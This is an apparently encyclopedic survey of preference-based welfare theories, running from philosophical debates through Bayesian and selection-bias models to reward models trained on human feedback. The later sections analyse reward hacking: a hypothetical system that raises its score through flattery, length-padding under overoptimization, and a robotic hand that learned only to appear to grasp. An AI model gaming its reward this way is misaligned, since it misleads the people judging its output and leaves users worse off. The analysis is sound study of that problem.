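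Fumagalli adds that every theory of welfare has contested cases, and that people's informed preferences usually concern things that most theories count as part of their welfare. He also argues that people with informed, consistent preferences tend to end up with higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". Inconsistent preferences can lose people money. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A. If she holds A, a dealer can charge her a dollar to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She then has the stamp she started with and three dollars less.

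But Hausman could use the same argument. If informed preferences *tend* to bring higher payoffs, the payoffs must be something other than the satisfaction of those preferences, since a tendency has to link two different things. The stamp collector's loss suggests that consistent preferences are a better guide to her welfare, which is an evidential claim. Fumagalli could reply that the payoffs are things she prefers on reflection, such as keeping her money. But then the argument supports his theory only for someone who already accepts that what she prefers on reflection is what is good for her.

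Economists who adopt the theory also have to work out what informed preferences people have. Fumagalli thinks they often can. If someone makes a few intransitive choices, economists can rely on the larger set of her choices that are consistent. They can test whether she understood her options by asking her questions with checkable answers, and they can track her eyes to see which options she looked at. He also relies on a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It treats one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, leaving aside choices that rest on a demonstrable mistake. When her choices between two options vary with some irrelevant feature of the situation, the method does not rank them.

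A supporter of the evidential account could use all these techniques. She would treat the result as better evidence, while Fumagalli treats it as a statement of what would benefit the person. It is also not clear that his theory covers more cases in practice. Bernheim admits that his approach "may not be very discerning" where inconsistent choices are pervasive, and those are among the cases in which the evidential account also fails.

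### Is there a rational person inside?

Many behavioural economists want to correct people's preferences for mistakes before using them to measure welfare. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden 2016) argues that this project treats each human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, and asks economists to find out what the inner agent wants. The paper argues that there is no good reason to believe such an agent exists.

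One objection starts from choices that change for no apparent reason. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students received a coffee mug and said at what prices they would sell it back. Others, who had no mug, chose between a mug and the same sums of money. Everyone faced the same choice between leaving with a mug and leaving with cash, but the median value was $7.12 for students who had been given a mug and $3.12 for the others. In a field experiment, workers ordered a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to order something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, in the late afternoon than just after lunch, whatever time of day the snack was due to arrive. Their hunger when they ordered was no reason to want a particular snack a week later. Something has clearly gone wrong in both experiments, but the results don't show whether $3.12 or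 $7.12 is the mistake.

Some mistakes are easy to identify. When several companies sell the same electricity at different tariffs, a household that misreads the terms and picks an expensive one has made a mistake, because price gives an objective ranking. Infante and colleagues point out that no such ranking exists for mugs, or for apples and Mars bars.

Critics object to one method of correcting preferences that was designed for doctors. Before losing consciousness, a patient answered questions about which risky treatments she would choose, and her answers contradict each other. The doctor fits a psychological model to the answers, with separate numbers for how far she misjudges probabilities and how much more heavily she weighs losses than gains. He then resets those numbers to the values that standard decision theory treats as unbiased and follows the "corrected" preferences. The method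 assumes that she has consistent values that her answers failed to express.

Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein wrote that people would often choose differently if they had complete information and unlimited powers of thought and self-control. Infante and his co-authors imagine such a person, SuperReasoner, who is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front of the counter. Its position might influence SuperReasoner too. He knows every fact about cake and has perfect self-control, but he still has to decide how much a small pleasure matters compared with his waistline, and intelligence and memory do not obviously determine the answer.

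In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), a reply to Hausman, the same three economists separate this into three criticisms. Psychologists can explain Joe's choices by how the display directs his attention, and calling one pattern of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation. Behavioural economists define errors as departures from correct reasoning without describing correct reasoning. Correct reasoning may also leave some options unranked, in which case a choice that varies with the display need not involve error.

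Fumagalli answers that his theory needs no inner agent. It requires preferences to be informed and consistent, and makes no claim about the mental process that produces them. This seems a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't resolve the worry about unranked options. Joe could be consistent and fully informed whether he always took the cake or always took the fruit. Fumagalli replies that in such cases economists can often recover a range of valuations. Suppose one person's valuations of a mug ran from $3.12 to $7.12, depending on how the experimenter put the question. An economist could say that buying it for $2 would benefit her and that buying it for $9 would not, but could not say whether she would benefit at a price within the range.

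### Does the objection reach the evidential account?

Hausman accepts that people have no inner rational agents, and he does not think welfare consists in satisfying corrected preferences. But he advises cost-benefit analysts not to rely on preferences distorted by flaws such as inattention, short-sightedness and undue optimism. To follow this advice, an analyst must be able to recognise such flaws.

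Hausman gives the example of a man who sometimes chooses cake over fruit, although he generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Hausman thinks the man's own attitudes show that fruit would serve him better, with no need for an inner agent to weigh things up. Infante and colleagues reply by adding detail to the story. Their version of the man, Joe, also cares about small pleasures and a bit of spontaneity. In front of the mirror he regrets the cake, but if he had left some money at home and could afford only the fruit, he might have regretted that in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which situation shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when he gives it.

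Hausman also suggests testing preferences in settings that present the options without bias. Infante and his co-authors doubt that anyone can identify such a setting. An experimenter can ask a person to choose between two options or to put a price on each. Neither method looks biased, but for some pairs of options people regularly choose one and put a higher price on the other.

These replies weaken Hausman's claim to know what matters most to Joe. They do less damage to the evidential account, which does not require Joe to have a stable ranking behind his changing choices. An economist who accepts it can treat his choice in the cafeteria and his regret at the mirror as weak, conflicting evidence, and also consider his blood sugar and whether he enjoys the cake. A behavioural economist who equates welfare with corrected preferences cannot turn to such evidence when Joe has no corrected preference,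 because on her view there is then no fact about what is better for him. But the economist who follows Hausman must also say how much health and enjoyment each contribute to Joe's welfare, and she cannot work that out from platitudes.

### Opportunity instead of welfare

Robert Sugden, one of the three economists, thinks policymakers should stop looking for people's true preferences. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), as Fanciullo describes it, Sugden proposes that economists judge policies by the opportunities people have. For each citizen, "more opportunity for that person is better than less", and people collectively should have as much opportunity as possible to make any voluntary transactions they might want.

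The proposal removes the need for much of the previous argument. The cafeteria sells the same food however the manager arranges the counter, so Joe's opportunities stay the same and the manager need not decide what he really wants. She would have a reason to add a dish that some customers would like to buy, but no reason to hide the cake for Joe's sake.

Fanciullo objects that opportunity is a means to a good life. He imagines someone who has every opportunity but sleeps through her whole life. Her life seems to have gone worse than that of someone who used the same opportunities to get what she wanted. Similarly, judged by opportunity, a policy that put a whole population to sleep could count as equal to one under which people flourished, provided both left the same transactions open.

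This is a serious objection if opportunity is supposed to measure how well people's lives go. Sugden might answer that it isn't supposed to, and that economists should let citizens look after their own welfare. That would be a coherent view of what governments are for, but would leave the welfare economist's question unanswered. A parent, a doctor or a pension fund sometimes has to choose on someone's behalf, and can't do this by leaving every option open. Opportunity can still be useful evidence. People with access to work, health care and friends have a better chance of living well, and Fanciullo suggests measuring such access because economists cannot measure what he thinks ultimately matters.

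### Genuine preferences

Fanciullo holds that what ultimately matters is whether people's genuine preferences appear to them to be satisfied. He distinguishes genuine preferences, which are based only on what attracts or repels a person, from behavioural preferences, which are based on whatever moves her. This distinction implies that economists have been measuring the wrong thing. Behavioural preferences determine choices, but someone who would rather endure ten minutes of torture than twenty isn't made better off by the ten minutes. A delicious meal that she never knew was available, on the other hand, might benefit her even though she had formed no preference for it.

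Fanciullo claims only that the apparent satisfaction of a genuine preference in itself makes a person *somewhat* better off. An addict who gets the drug gains something but may lose much more afterwards. Someone who takes on a harm for a friend she longs to help gains a little from seeing the friend safe, but the pain may still leave her worse off overall. The word "apparent" also invites an objection, because a man who is deceived about having a loving family gets as much apparent satisfaction as a man who has one. Fanciullo replies that the deceived man is at least a little better off for believing it, which is plausible but does not show that he is as well off as the other man.

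Fanciullo uses this account to explain why Hausman's conditions seem right. If a person chooses in her own interest, she chooses according to what genuinely attracts and repels her. If she also knows her options and reasons well, she gets what attracts her and avoids what repels her as far as her circumstances allow. This would give "self-interested" a meaning that avoids the problems with the three readings above, since it depends neither on what the preference is about nor on beliefs about welfare. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) disputes Hausman's account of preference and argues that economics can do without an explicit definition of the term.

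The explanation creates a problem for welfare economics. Fanciullo thinks choices are too weakly connected to genuine preferences even to count as evidence of them, and one of his examples is the dreaded visit to the dentist. He doubts that asking people what they genuinely prefer would be much better, since they are often wrong about their own feelings.

The dentist example shows less than he supposes. A woman who loathes the drill also loathes toothache, and she goes because she expects to suffer less over the year. Her choice goes against her genuine preference if we consider only the appointment, but it fits what she is genuinely averse to over the year. It is also good evidence that the visit is better for her, since she knows the facts and is acting for her own sake. The gap between choice and attraction is wider when someone acts from duty, as Jill did when she kept her promise to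 stay sober, and Fanciullo and Hausman agree that such a choice reveals little about the chooser's welfare.

### Reasons to follow a preference that is poor evidence

Sunstein and Thaler use the example of a cafeteria to argue that a manager cannot avoid influencing her customers, since she has to arrange the food in some way. They say that she should make customers "better off, as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues observe that this wording makes paternalism easier to accept. A planner who describes people's choices as mistakes can present herself as helping them get what they really want, whereas a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate does not pretend that the child is making an error by the child's own standards.

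On the evidential account, an official who taxes cigarettes to help a smoker, because she thinks his choice is poor evidence of his welfare, is relying on her own judgement of what is good for him. She may well be right, but she cannot claim to be carrying out his hidden wishes. The account implies nothing about what governments should do, though its openness about such judgements may make it look more paternalistic than its rivals. Whether a policy would benefit someone and whether anyone may impose it on him are separate questions. Hausman is willing to correct preferences when measuring welfare, but has serious reservations about using nudges in policy.

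Respect for a person's autonomy, her right to run her own life, is a reason to follow her preferences even when they are poor evidence of her welfare. A healthy man who refuses cheap health insurance may well be choosing badly, but many people would think the decision is his, at least if nobody else has to pay when he falls ill. Hersch notes that respect for autonomy may favour using preferences over other measures, but that it does not show they measure welfare better.

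Respect for people's decisions and evidence of their welfare are reasons to satisfy different preferences. Respect concerns what people have actually decided, so it gives little support to satisfying corrected preferences. A doctor who overrides a conscious patient's refusal because a "purified" version of her would have agreed has hardly respected her. Respect is also a stronger reason when a decision concerns the person's own life. If a resident would pay $30 a year for a clean lake, an analyst who adds her $30 to everyone else's is not leaving her to run her own life. She hasn't been asked to decide anything, and a rich neighbour's wishes may count for ten times as much. A referendum would come closer to respecting the residents' decisions, though the analyst would learn less from it about how much each of them would gain.

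Some defeaters weaken both reasons. When a salesman frightens an elderly man into wanting an expensive alarm, the man's preference is poor evidence of his welfare, and it is doubtful whether the decision to buy is fully his own. A promise weakens only the evidential reason. If Jill chooses water because of a promise, her choice is little evidence of her welfare, but it would still be wrong to pour her wine on the grounds that she would enjoy it.

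### Where the accounts disagree

An economist would often give the same advice whether she took informed preferences to be welfare itself or evidence of it. The table compares the two accounts on four cases.

| Case | Informed preferences constitute welfare | Preferences are evidence of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A household misreads a tariff and overpays for electricity | The cheaper tariff is better for it | The cheaper tariff is almost certainly better for it |
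| A mildly hungry woman knowingly gives her sandwich to a famished stranger | She is better off, unless the theory leaves out preferences that aim at other people's good | Her choice says little about her own welfare, and hunger probably leaves her slightly worse off |
| A man hopes that someone he once met will do well, and she does, but he never finds out | He is better off on some versions of the theory | He has probably gained nothing |
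| Joe takes cake or fruit depending on the display | Neither is better for him unless he has an informed preference that settles it | One may be better for him, and his health and enjoyment are evidence of which |

Fumagalli notes that defenders of informed preferences may take different positions on cases like the sandwich and the distant acquaintance. They can avoid the verdicts in these cases by counting only preferences that concern a person's own life. But they then face the question again of which preferences those are, and the cases of the marathon runner and the sick girl's father show how hard it is to answer.

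Joe's case matters more for policy, because many real choices vary with how the options are presented. If Joe has no informed preference between cake and fruit, a theorist who thinks informed preferences constitute his welfare should say there is no fact about which is better for him. On the evidential account, there may be a fact that nobody knows yet. Both theorists would check whether Joe understood what was on the counter and might watch what he picked on other days, but only the evidential theorist would then have a reason to look at how he feels an hour after lunch.

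## Formal models of how strongly a preference supports a judgement about welfare

An economist who accepts the evidential account still has to decide how strongly one person's preference for A over B supports the judgement that A is better for people. She can use probability theory to calculate this once she has estimated numerically how reliable preferences are and how they might go wrong.

### Ten people who agree

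Suppose an official wants to know which of two school lunches, A or B, is better for pupils, and at first thinks each is equally likely to be better. Suppose also that a pupil prefers the better lunch 80% of the time, and that pupils make mistakes independently of one another. These figures are invented. In 1,000 such decisions, A is better in 500, and a pupil prefers A in 400 of those. B is better in the other 500, and he wrongly prefers A in 100 of those. So A is better in 400 of the 500 decisions in which he prefers it, or 80%.

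Bayes' rule generalises this. The official multiplies her starting odds that A is better by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if A is better than if B is. Here the ratio is 80 to 20, so each pupil who prefers A multiplies the odds by four. If she starts at even odds, they are 64 to 1 after three such pupils and more than a million to 1 after ten.

Those odds depend on the pupils' mistakes being independent. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a shared defeater, a cartoon campaign by the company behind lunch A that makes every pupil prefer A, whichever lunch is better. The campaign then affects 100 of the 1,000 decisions, and A is better in 50 of those. In the other 900, pupils judge as before. A given pupil prefers A in 410 of the decisions where A is better (360 on his own judgement and 50 because of the campaign) and in 140 of those where B is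 better (90 and 50). Given his preference, the probability that A is better is now only 410 in 550, or about 75%.

The defeater matters much more with ten pupils. Without a campaign, ten pupils who are each right 80% of the time will all pick the better lunch in only about 11% of cases, and they will almost never all pick the worse one. With a campaign, they always all pick A. So all ten prefer A in about 98 of the decisions where A is better (48 without a campaign and 50 with one) and in about 50 of those where B is better. When all ten prefer A, the chance that A is better is therefore only 66%.

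| Pupils asked, all preferring A | Chance that A is better if no campaign is possible | Chance that A is better if a campaign is 10% likely | Chance that there was a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% | 18% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% | 30% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 66% | 67% |

After the third pupil, each additional pupil who agrees makes the official less confident, because people who often make mistakes should sometimes disagree. When they never do, the most likely explanation is that something other than the quality of the lunch is determining their answers.

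Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, modelled the same effect in police line-ups. They used estimates from earlier experiments that witnesses identify a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. If one line-up in 100 is so badly run that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not, then starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses provide weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues note that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant whom all the judges voted to condemn.

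Some disagreement can therefore strengthen the case. If nine pupils preferred A and one preferred B, the official could rule out a campaign that sways everybody, and A would almost certainly be better. A more realistic campaign might sway 95% of pupils. On that assumption, A would be 72% likely to be better if all ten pupils preferred it, and 90% likely if nine did.

She may therefore also learn more by finding out how the pupils formed their preference than by asking more pupils. In the original example, an eleventh pupil from the same school who prefers A lowers her confidence from 66% to 64%. A pupil who prefers A and cannot have seen the campaign raises it to 89%. Shared influences are a common problem for anyone who counts preferences, because false beliefs, manipulation and adaptation to deprivation, all defeaters that philosophers discuss, can each affect many people at once.

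### The option that scores best

An official often has to choose among many options, and she usually takes the one that people rate highest. Choosing the highest-rated option introduces another error, even if people have no defeater in common.

Suppose she has 100 menus, and each menu's score is its effect on pupils' welfare plus an error. The effects and errors are independent, and both are normally distributed across menus with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.4. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning menu scores about 3.5. The error contributes half of the variation in scores, so on average it also contributes half of the winning score, which leaves an expected welfare effect of about 1.8. The winning menu is probably better than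 most, but its score probably overstates its effect on welfare.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If the errors average zero,

expected welfare = average welfare + (score − average score) × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of welfare and E is the variance of the error. If the error varies three times as much as welfare does, only a quarter of the apparent advantage is real. Statisticians know this as regression to the mean, and decision theorists call it the optimizer's curse.

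Choosing the top-scoring menu is still sensible. It gives 1.8, compared with 0 for a menu picked at random and about 2.5 for a perfect judge's choice. The correction shrinks every score in the same proportion, so it does not change which menu comes first, but it matters when the official compares the winner with something she measures in another way. If she knows from medical evidence that a free breakfast would raise pupils' welfare by 2, she should prefer it to a menu that scored 3.5.

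She can also reduce the error by asking more pupils. If nine pupils rate each menu and their errors are independent, the variance of the average error falls to a ninth, and the winner's expected welfare rises to about 2.4. But if half of the error variance comes from something that affects all pupils' ratings of a menu in the same way, such as its sugar content, an unlimited number of pupils would raise the winner's expected welfare only to about 2.0.

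A similar bias arises when someone tests a single option and keeps it only if it appears to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example in which a change makes users worse off by 1 unit and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 unit. The test shows an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages about 1.53 units, so the harmful change appears to help by about half a unit.

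In principle, the official can correct for all this by using Bayes' rule, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, but the calculation is often too large to carry out. She also has to know how the errors are distributed. The result that exactly half the lead is error assumes that welfare and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines what happens when they are not normal. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With normal errors, the correlation between measure and goal weakens only slowly as someone pushes the measure up, but it can become negative if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. For example, if people greatly overrate one addictive snack among a hundred foods, it will rank first regardless of its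 effect on their welfare.

### When raising the error is cheaper

So far the official has chosen from a fixed list, on which a higher score always means higher expected welfare. A system that *produces* the options can change their scores, and it may be easier to increase the errors in those scores than to increase welfare.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system can divide ten units of effort between checking facts and flattering the reader. Each unit of fact-checking raises both the reader's welfare and the answer's score by 1. Each unit of flattery raises the score by 2 and does nothing for the reader. A system that maximises the score will put all ten units into flattery, which raises the score by 20 and leaves the reader no better off, although fact-checking would have raised her welfare by 10. An analyst who applied the earlier correction and halved the score would still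 credit the answer with a benefit of 10. If each unit of flattery also lowers the reader's welfare by half a point, for instance by making her overconfident, she ends up 5 points worse off and the score is still 20.

The formula fails here because the size of the error depends on what the system does to get a high score, whereas the formula treats the error as independent chance. This can happen without deliberate manipulation. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Longer answers may always have been better among those a reward model learned from, so it scores length highly, and training then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Or length and quality may have gone together only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding an answer adds length without adding information. In their experiments with language models, true quality rose at first and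 then fell as training pushed the score up, which is impossible under the simple formula.

### Choices that conflict

In each of these examples there is a fact about which option is better, and preferences are noisy evidence of it. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008) proposes the criterion that Fumagalli relies on, which needs no such fact. The criterion is meant to let economists judge what is better for someone from her choices alone, even when those choices are inconsistent.

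They describe each choice situation by the set of available options and what they call the ancillary condition, a feature of the setting that may affect what a person chooses but that a planner should disregard when judging the result. Examples of ancillary conditions are the order of dishes on a menu, which option is the default, and when the person chooses. To tell options and ancillary conditions apart, they suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. If a planner picks a car for a woman, its colour matters to her just as much as if she had picked it, so colour belongs to the option. The fact that she would have chosen in the late afternoon concerns only her act of choosing, so it belongs to the ancillary condition.

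The economist next decides which choice situations to use as guidance. One option is *unambiguously chosen* over another, and counts as better for the person, exactly when the person never chooses the second in those situations when the first is available.

This relation cannot form a cycle, even if the person's choices do. If she unambiguously chose A over B, B over C and C over A, she could not choose anything when offered all three, because the presence of A rules out B, B rules out C, and C rules out A. But she has to choose something, so such a cycle is impossible. The stamp collector, for example, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she takes A when offered all three, she unambiguously chooses A over B and B over C. The criterion does not rank A against C, because she takes C when only those two are on offer but A when B is also available. An economist who follows the criterion will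 therefore not approve of all three of the trades that would cost the collector money.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that if a person would choose an option in some situation that counts, no other option available in that situation is better for her according to their criterion. Every other criterion with this property ranks fewer pairs of options.

The criterion often gives no ranking. Suppose that on Monday someone orders fruit for Friday, and on Friday he takes cake. If both choices count, the criterion ranks neither option above the other. Some economists would say that Monday's choice is the better guide because temptation was far away. Others would say that Friday's is, because people appreciate cake properly only when it is in front of them. According to Bernheim and Rangel, choices cannot settle this. Asking the man which choice should count does not help either, since he has to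 answer before Friday, at a distance from the cake, and his answer is another choice whose authority somebody could dispute.

The rankings given by Bernheim and Rangel's criterion come close to those of standard welfare economics when inconsistencies in a person's choices are small, but the criterion may rank very few options when they are large and frequent. A shopper might take strawberry jam whenever it is offered with just one other flavour, but take nothing when there are thirty flavours. Bernheim and Rangel think his choices can reasonably be read as showing either that strawberry is best for him or that taking nothing is.

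#### Excluding suspect choices

An economist can get more rankings of a person's options by excluding some of the situations in which she chooses. Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding those in which she misunderstands her options because she overlooks some of them, forgets relevant facts, predicts consequences wrongly or has been slow to learn from experience. An economist can identify these situations using evidence other than choices, such as tests of her knowledge, her own reports of mistakes, or findings from psychology and neuroscience. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. An economist shouldn't infer that they wanted to be hit by a car, and should rely on what they do when they are paying attention. On this approach, a mistake is a choice in an excluded situation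 that the person's choices in the remaining situations contradict.

Leaving out a situation can add rankings of this kind but never remove them, because fewer choices remain to conflict. The additional evidence is used only to decide whether a choice counts, and choices remain the guide to what is better. When nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose judgement is intact.

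Excluding a suspect choice resembles finding a defeater, but the two rest on different ideas of welfare. Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices give guidance "because they are choices", whatever may lie behind them. In a later paper, Bernheim confirms that their framework defines welfare by choice rather than as well-being. If a woman chooses fruit 99 times and cake once, and all 100 choices count, their criterion does not rank the two. On the evidential account, however, 99 choices against one would usually be good evidence that fruit is better for her.

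In other cases the criterion ranks options even though the evidence is weak. If Jill always keeps her promise to drink water, then water is unambiguously chosen over wine, and she has not misunderstood her options. The same is true of Sen's subjugated housewife if she turns down every job she hears about. The criterion detects errors only when a person's choices conflict, so it can miss a distortion that affects every choice, just as the official would be misled if she trusted ten unanimous pupils.

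### A platform that measures engagement

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, treat one side of a user's conflicting choices as the better guide to welfare. They compare a social media platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has finished it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. In their model the platform aims to make its users better off, so its mistakes come from misinterpreting their behaviour and would occur even without a profit motive.

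A user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and the considered self looks ahead. After each item there is some probability *q* that the considered self still wants more. Until it has had enough, it gets an average value *v* from each item, and it gets nothing from items after that. Viewing any item also costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. Each item has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self, in which case she goes on to the next item whether or not the considered self wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". Averaged over visits, this gives

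items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit that the considered self wants, and the second covers the part in which the user is stuck. The considered self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected net gain is negative.

Suppose, for illustration, that *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 80%. On average the considered self wants five items and gains 2 from each, for a total of 10. The platform now makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

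| Moreishness (*p*) | Average items viewed | User's average net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 80% | 9 | 6 |
| 90% | 14 | 1 |
| 92% | 0 | 0 |

The platform can measure only the number of items viewed, which nearly triples and then falls to zero when the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that along such a path, the level of moreishness that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net gain of zero.

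The platform might instead have increased engagement by making content that interests the considered self for longer. If *q* rises to about 89% and *p* stays at zero, the user again views nine items on average, but her net gain is 18. The platform therefore cannot tell from average engagement whether her net gain is 6 or 18.

Moreishness can benefit the user when more moreish content is also more valuable. Suppose *v* rises steadily from 3 towards 4 as *p* rises from 0 towards 100%. The user's net gain then increases from 10 to about 11.5 as *p* reaches 55%, and falls after that. Engagement keeps rising until *p* is about 94%, when she views nearly 20 items and her net gain is zero.

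Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item. For example, a series of ten instructional videos can hold people's interest for longer than one short video that would have answered their question, while giving them less value per video. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best policy for users.

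A platform needs other evidence to tell which case it is in. It could ask people after a visit how satisfied they were. This would help because, in the model, if the impulsive self is more persistent than the considered self (*p* is greater than *q*), longer visits beyond a certain length go with lower net gains, and if *q* is greater the reverse is true. The platform could also ask users how long they had wanted to stay and compare this with how long they stayed. Or it could count how many people visit. The model assumes that the considered self decides on visits and knows roughly what to expect, so a visit is good evidence that the person expects to gain, but its length is poor evidence of how much.

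These results depend on the assumption that the considered self's preferences are the user's "actual" ones, which Kleinberg and colleagues do not defend at length. Infante and colleagues would ask why the self that regrets the cake in front of the mirror has more authority than the self that enjoyed it in the cafeteria, and the model does not settle this question. The model also leaves out how past use can change what people want later, so it describes overeating better than addiction.

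### Two inferences in training on human feedback

Developers who train an AI system on human feedback infer people's preferences from their clicks, then infer what is good for them from those preferences. A reward model's score combines these two inferences, which are easier to analyze separately.

For the inference from feedback to preference, developers usually rely on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a single score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, then

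chance that a person picks A over B = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ),

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If 80 people in 100 pick A over B, the model puts A about 1.4 points ahead. If 80 in 100 also pick B over C, it puts B 1.4 points ahead of C, and predicts that 94 in 100 would pick A over C.

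The model allows for people who hesitate or slip, but it uses one score per answer to explain everybody's choices. An 80% share for A could come from 100 people who each lean slightly towards A, or from 80 who strongly prefer A and 20 who strongly prefer B. The scores are the same in both cases, but in the second, a system that always gives answer A does not give 20 people the answer they strongly prefer. The model's predictions also depend only on the differences between scores, so a high score does not show that an answer is better for the reader than no answer at all.

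Even if the first inference were perfect, so that the reward model always predicted correctly which answer people prefer, that answer might not be better for them. The official's 80% applies to this second inference, from preference to welfare, because it is the chance that a person prefers what is better for her. The 80% in the Bradley–Terry example is the share of people who pick A, which could be just as high if A were worse but sounded more confident.

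Suppose a reward model picks the answer people prefer 90% of the time, the preferred answer is better for them 80% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. The answer with the higher score is then better for people in 74% of cases, made up of 72% where both inferences are correct and 2% where both are wrong and the errors cancel out. A perfect reward model would raise this to 80%, but more feedback of the same kind could not raise it further, because the remaining errors are in the preferences.

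Gao and colleagues similarly distinguish a reward model that misjudges people's labels from labels that fail to match what people intended. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their experiments test only the first problem, since they used a larger reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. Neither comparison extends to welfare, because people can get exactly what they intended and still be worse off.

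Training magnifies any remaining errors in the scores. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes training on feedback as "exponential tilting", or multiplying the probability of each possible answer by an amount that grows exponentially with its score. With the simplest weighting, a two-point lead multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about seven, and doubling the strength of training raises that to about 55. Users benefit if the lead reflects real quality, but if it comes from a scoring mistake, stronger training makes the system repeat the mistake more often. Gans argues that training on a misaligned reward can make things worse in this way.

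### Where the numbers come from

An economist cannot use any of these models to find out how reliable preferences are. The official assumed that pupils prefer the better lunch 80% of the time, and she could not have learned this from their preferences, however many she collected. She could learn at most how often pupils agree. If each pupil is right 80% of the time, two pupils will both be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they will agree 68% of the time. If each is right only 20% of the time, those two figures are reversed, and they will still agree 68% of the time. The official therefore could not tell from their preferences alone whether pupils usually prefer the better lunch or the worse one.

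The selection example has the same gap. If the scores of 100 menus have a variance of 2, the official can estimate part of the error by having several pupils rate each menu and comparing their ratings. But this can't distinguish an error that all the pupils share from a real difference between menus. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the problem by letting choices define what is better, and Kleinberg and colleagues by naming one self as the authority, but neither step is a discovery about welfare. The reliability figure still has to come from outside evidence, such as people's health a year later or how they felt at the time.

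## Experiments and surveys that compare choices with how people fare

Psychologists and economists have tested how reliably preferences indicate welfare by comparing what people chose with how they fared. They have used several standards of welfare, including minute-to-minute pain, money, mood, and people's answers to questions about their lives as a whole. The same choice can look mistaken by one standard and sensible by another.

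### Sixty seconds of cold water or ninety

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment with two painful trials. In the short trial, participants held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15 °C. Most participants still found the extra 30 seconds painful, though less so. Some did the short trial first and others the long one. When asked afterward which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

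Kahneman thought this was a mistake, because the long trial contains all the pain of the short one and half a minute more. He distinguished "decision utility", which economists infer from choices, from "experienced utility", which is how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts. He valued a whole episode by adding up how good or bad each moment felt. Read, in *Back to Kahneman*, discusses a 1997 article in which Kahneman and two co-authors adopted this hedonic standard without endorsing everything Jeremy Bentham had claimed about pleasure and pain. Hausman criticised the stronger view, which he associated with Kahneman, that welfare is such a sum.

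Kahneman and colleagues explained the choice by what psychologists now call the peak-end rule. People judge a past episode mainly by how it felt at its worst (or best) moment and at its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. In an invented example, a participant's pain is 8 out of 10 throughout the first minute of either trial, then falls steadily to 5 over the extra half-minute of the long trial.

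| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain (points × minutes) | 8 | 11.25 |
| Average pain | 8 | 7.5 |
| Average of the worst and last moments | 8 | 6.5 |

Participants would prefer the long trial whether they judged by the worst and last moments or by the average. The experiment therefore suggests that they did not add up their pain, but it does not show which shortcut they used. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 estimates from later research and found the same ambiguity. People's ratings of past experiences correlated at 0.58 with the peak and the end, about as strongly as with the average of the whole experience, and duration made almost no difference.

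### Patients who remember less pain

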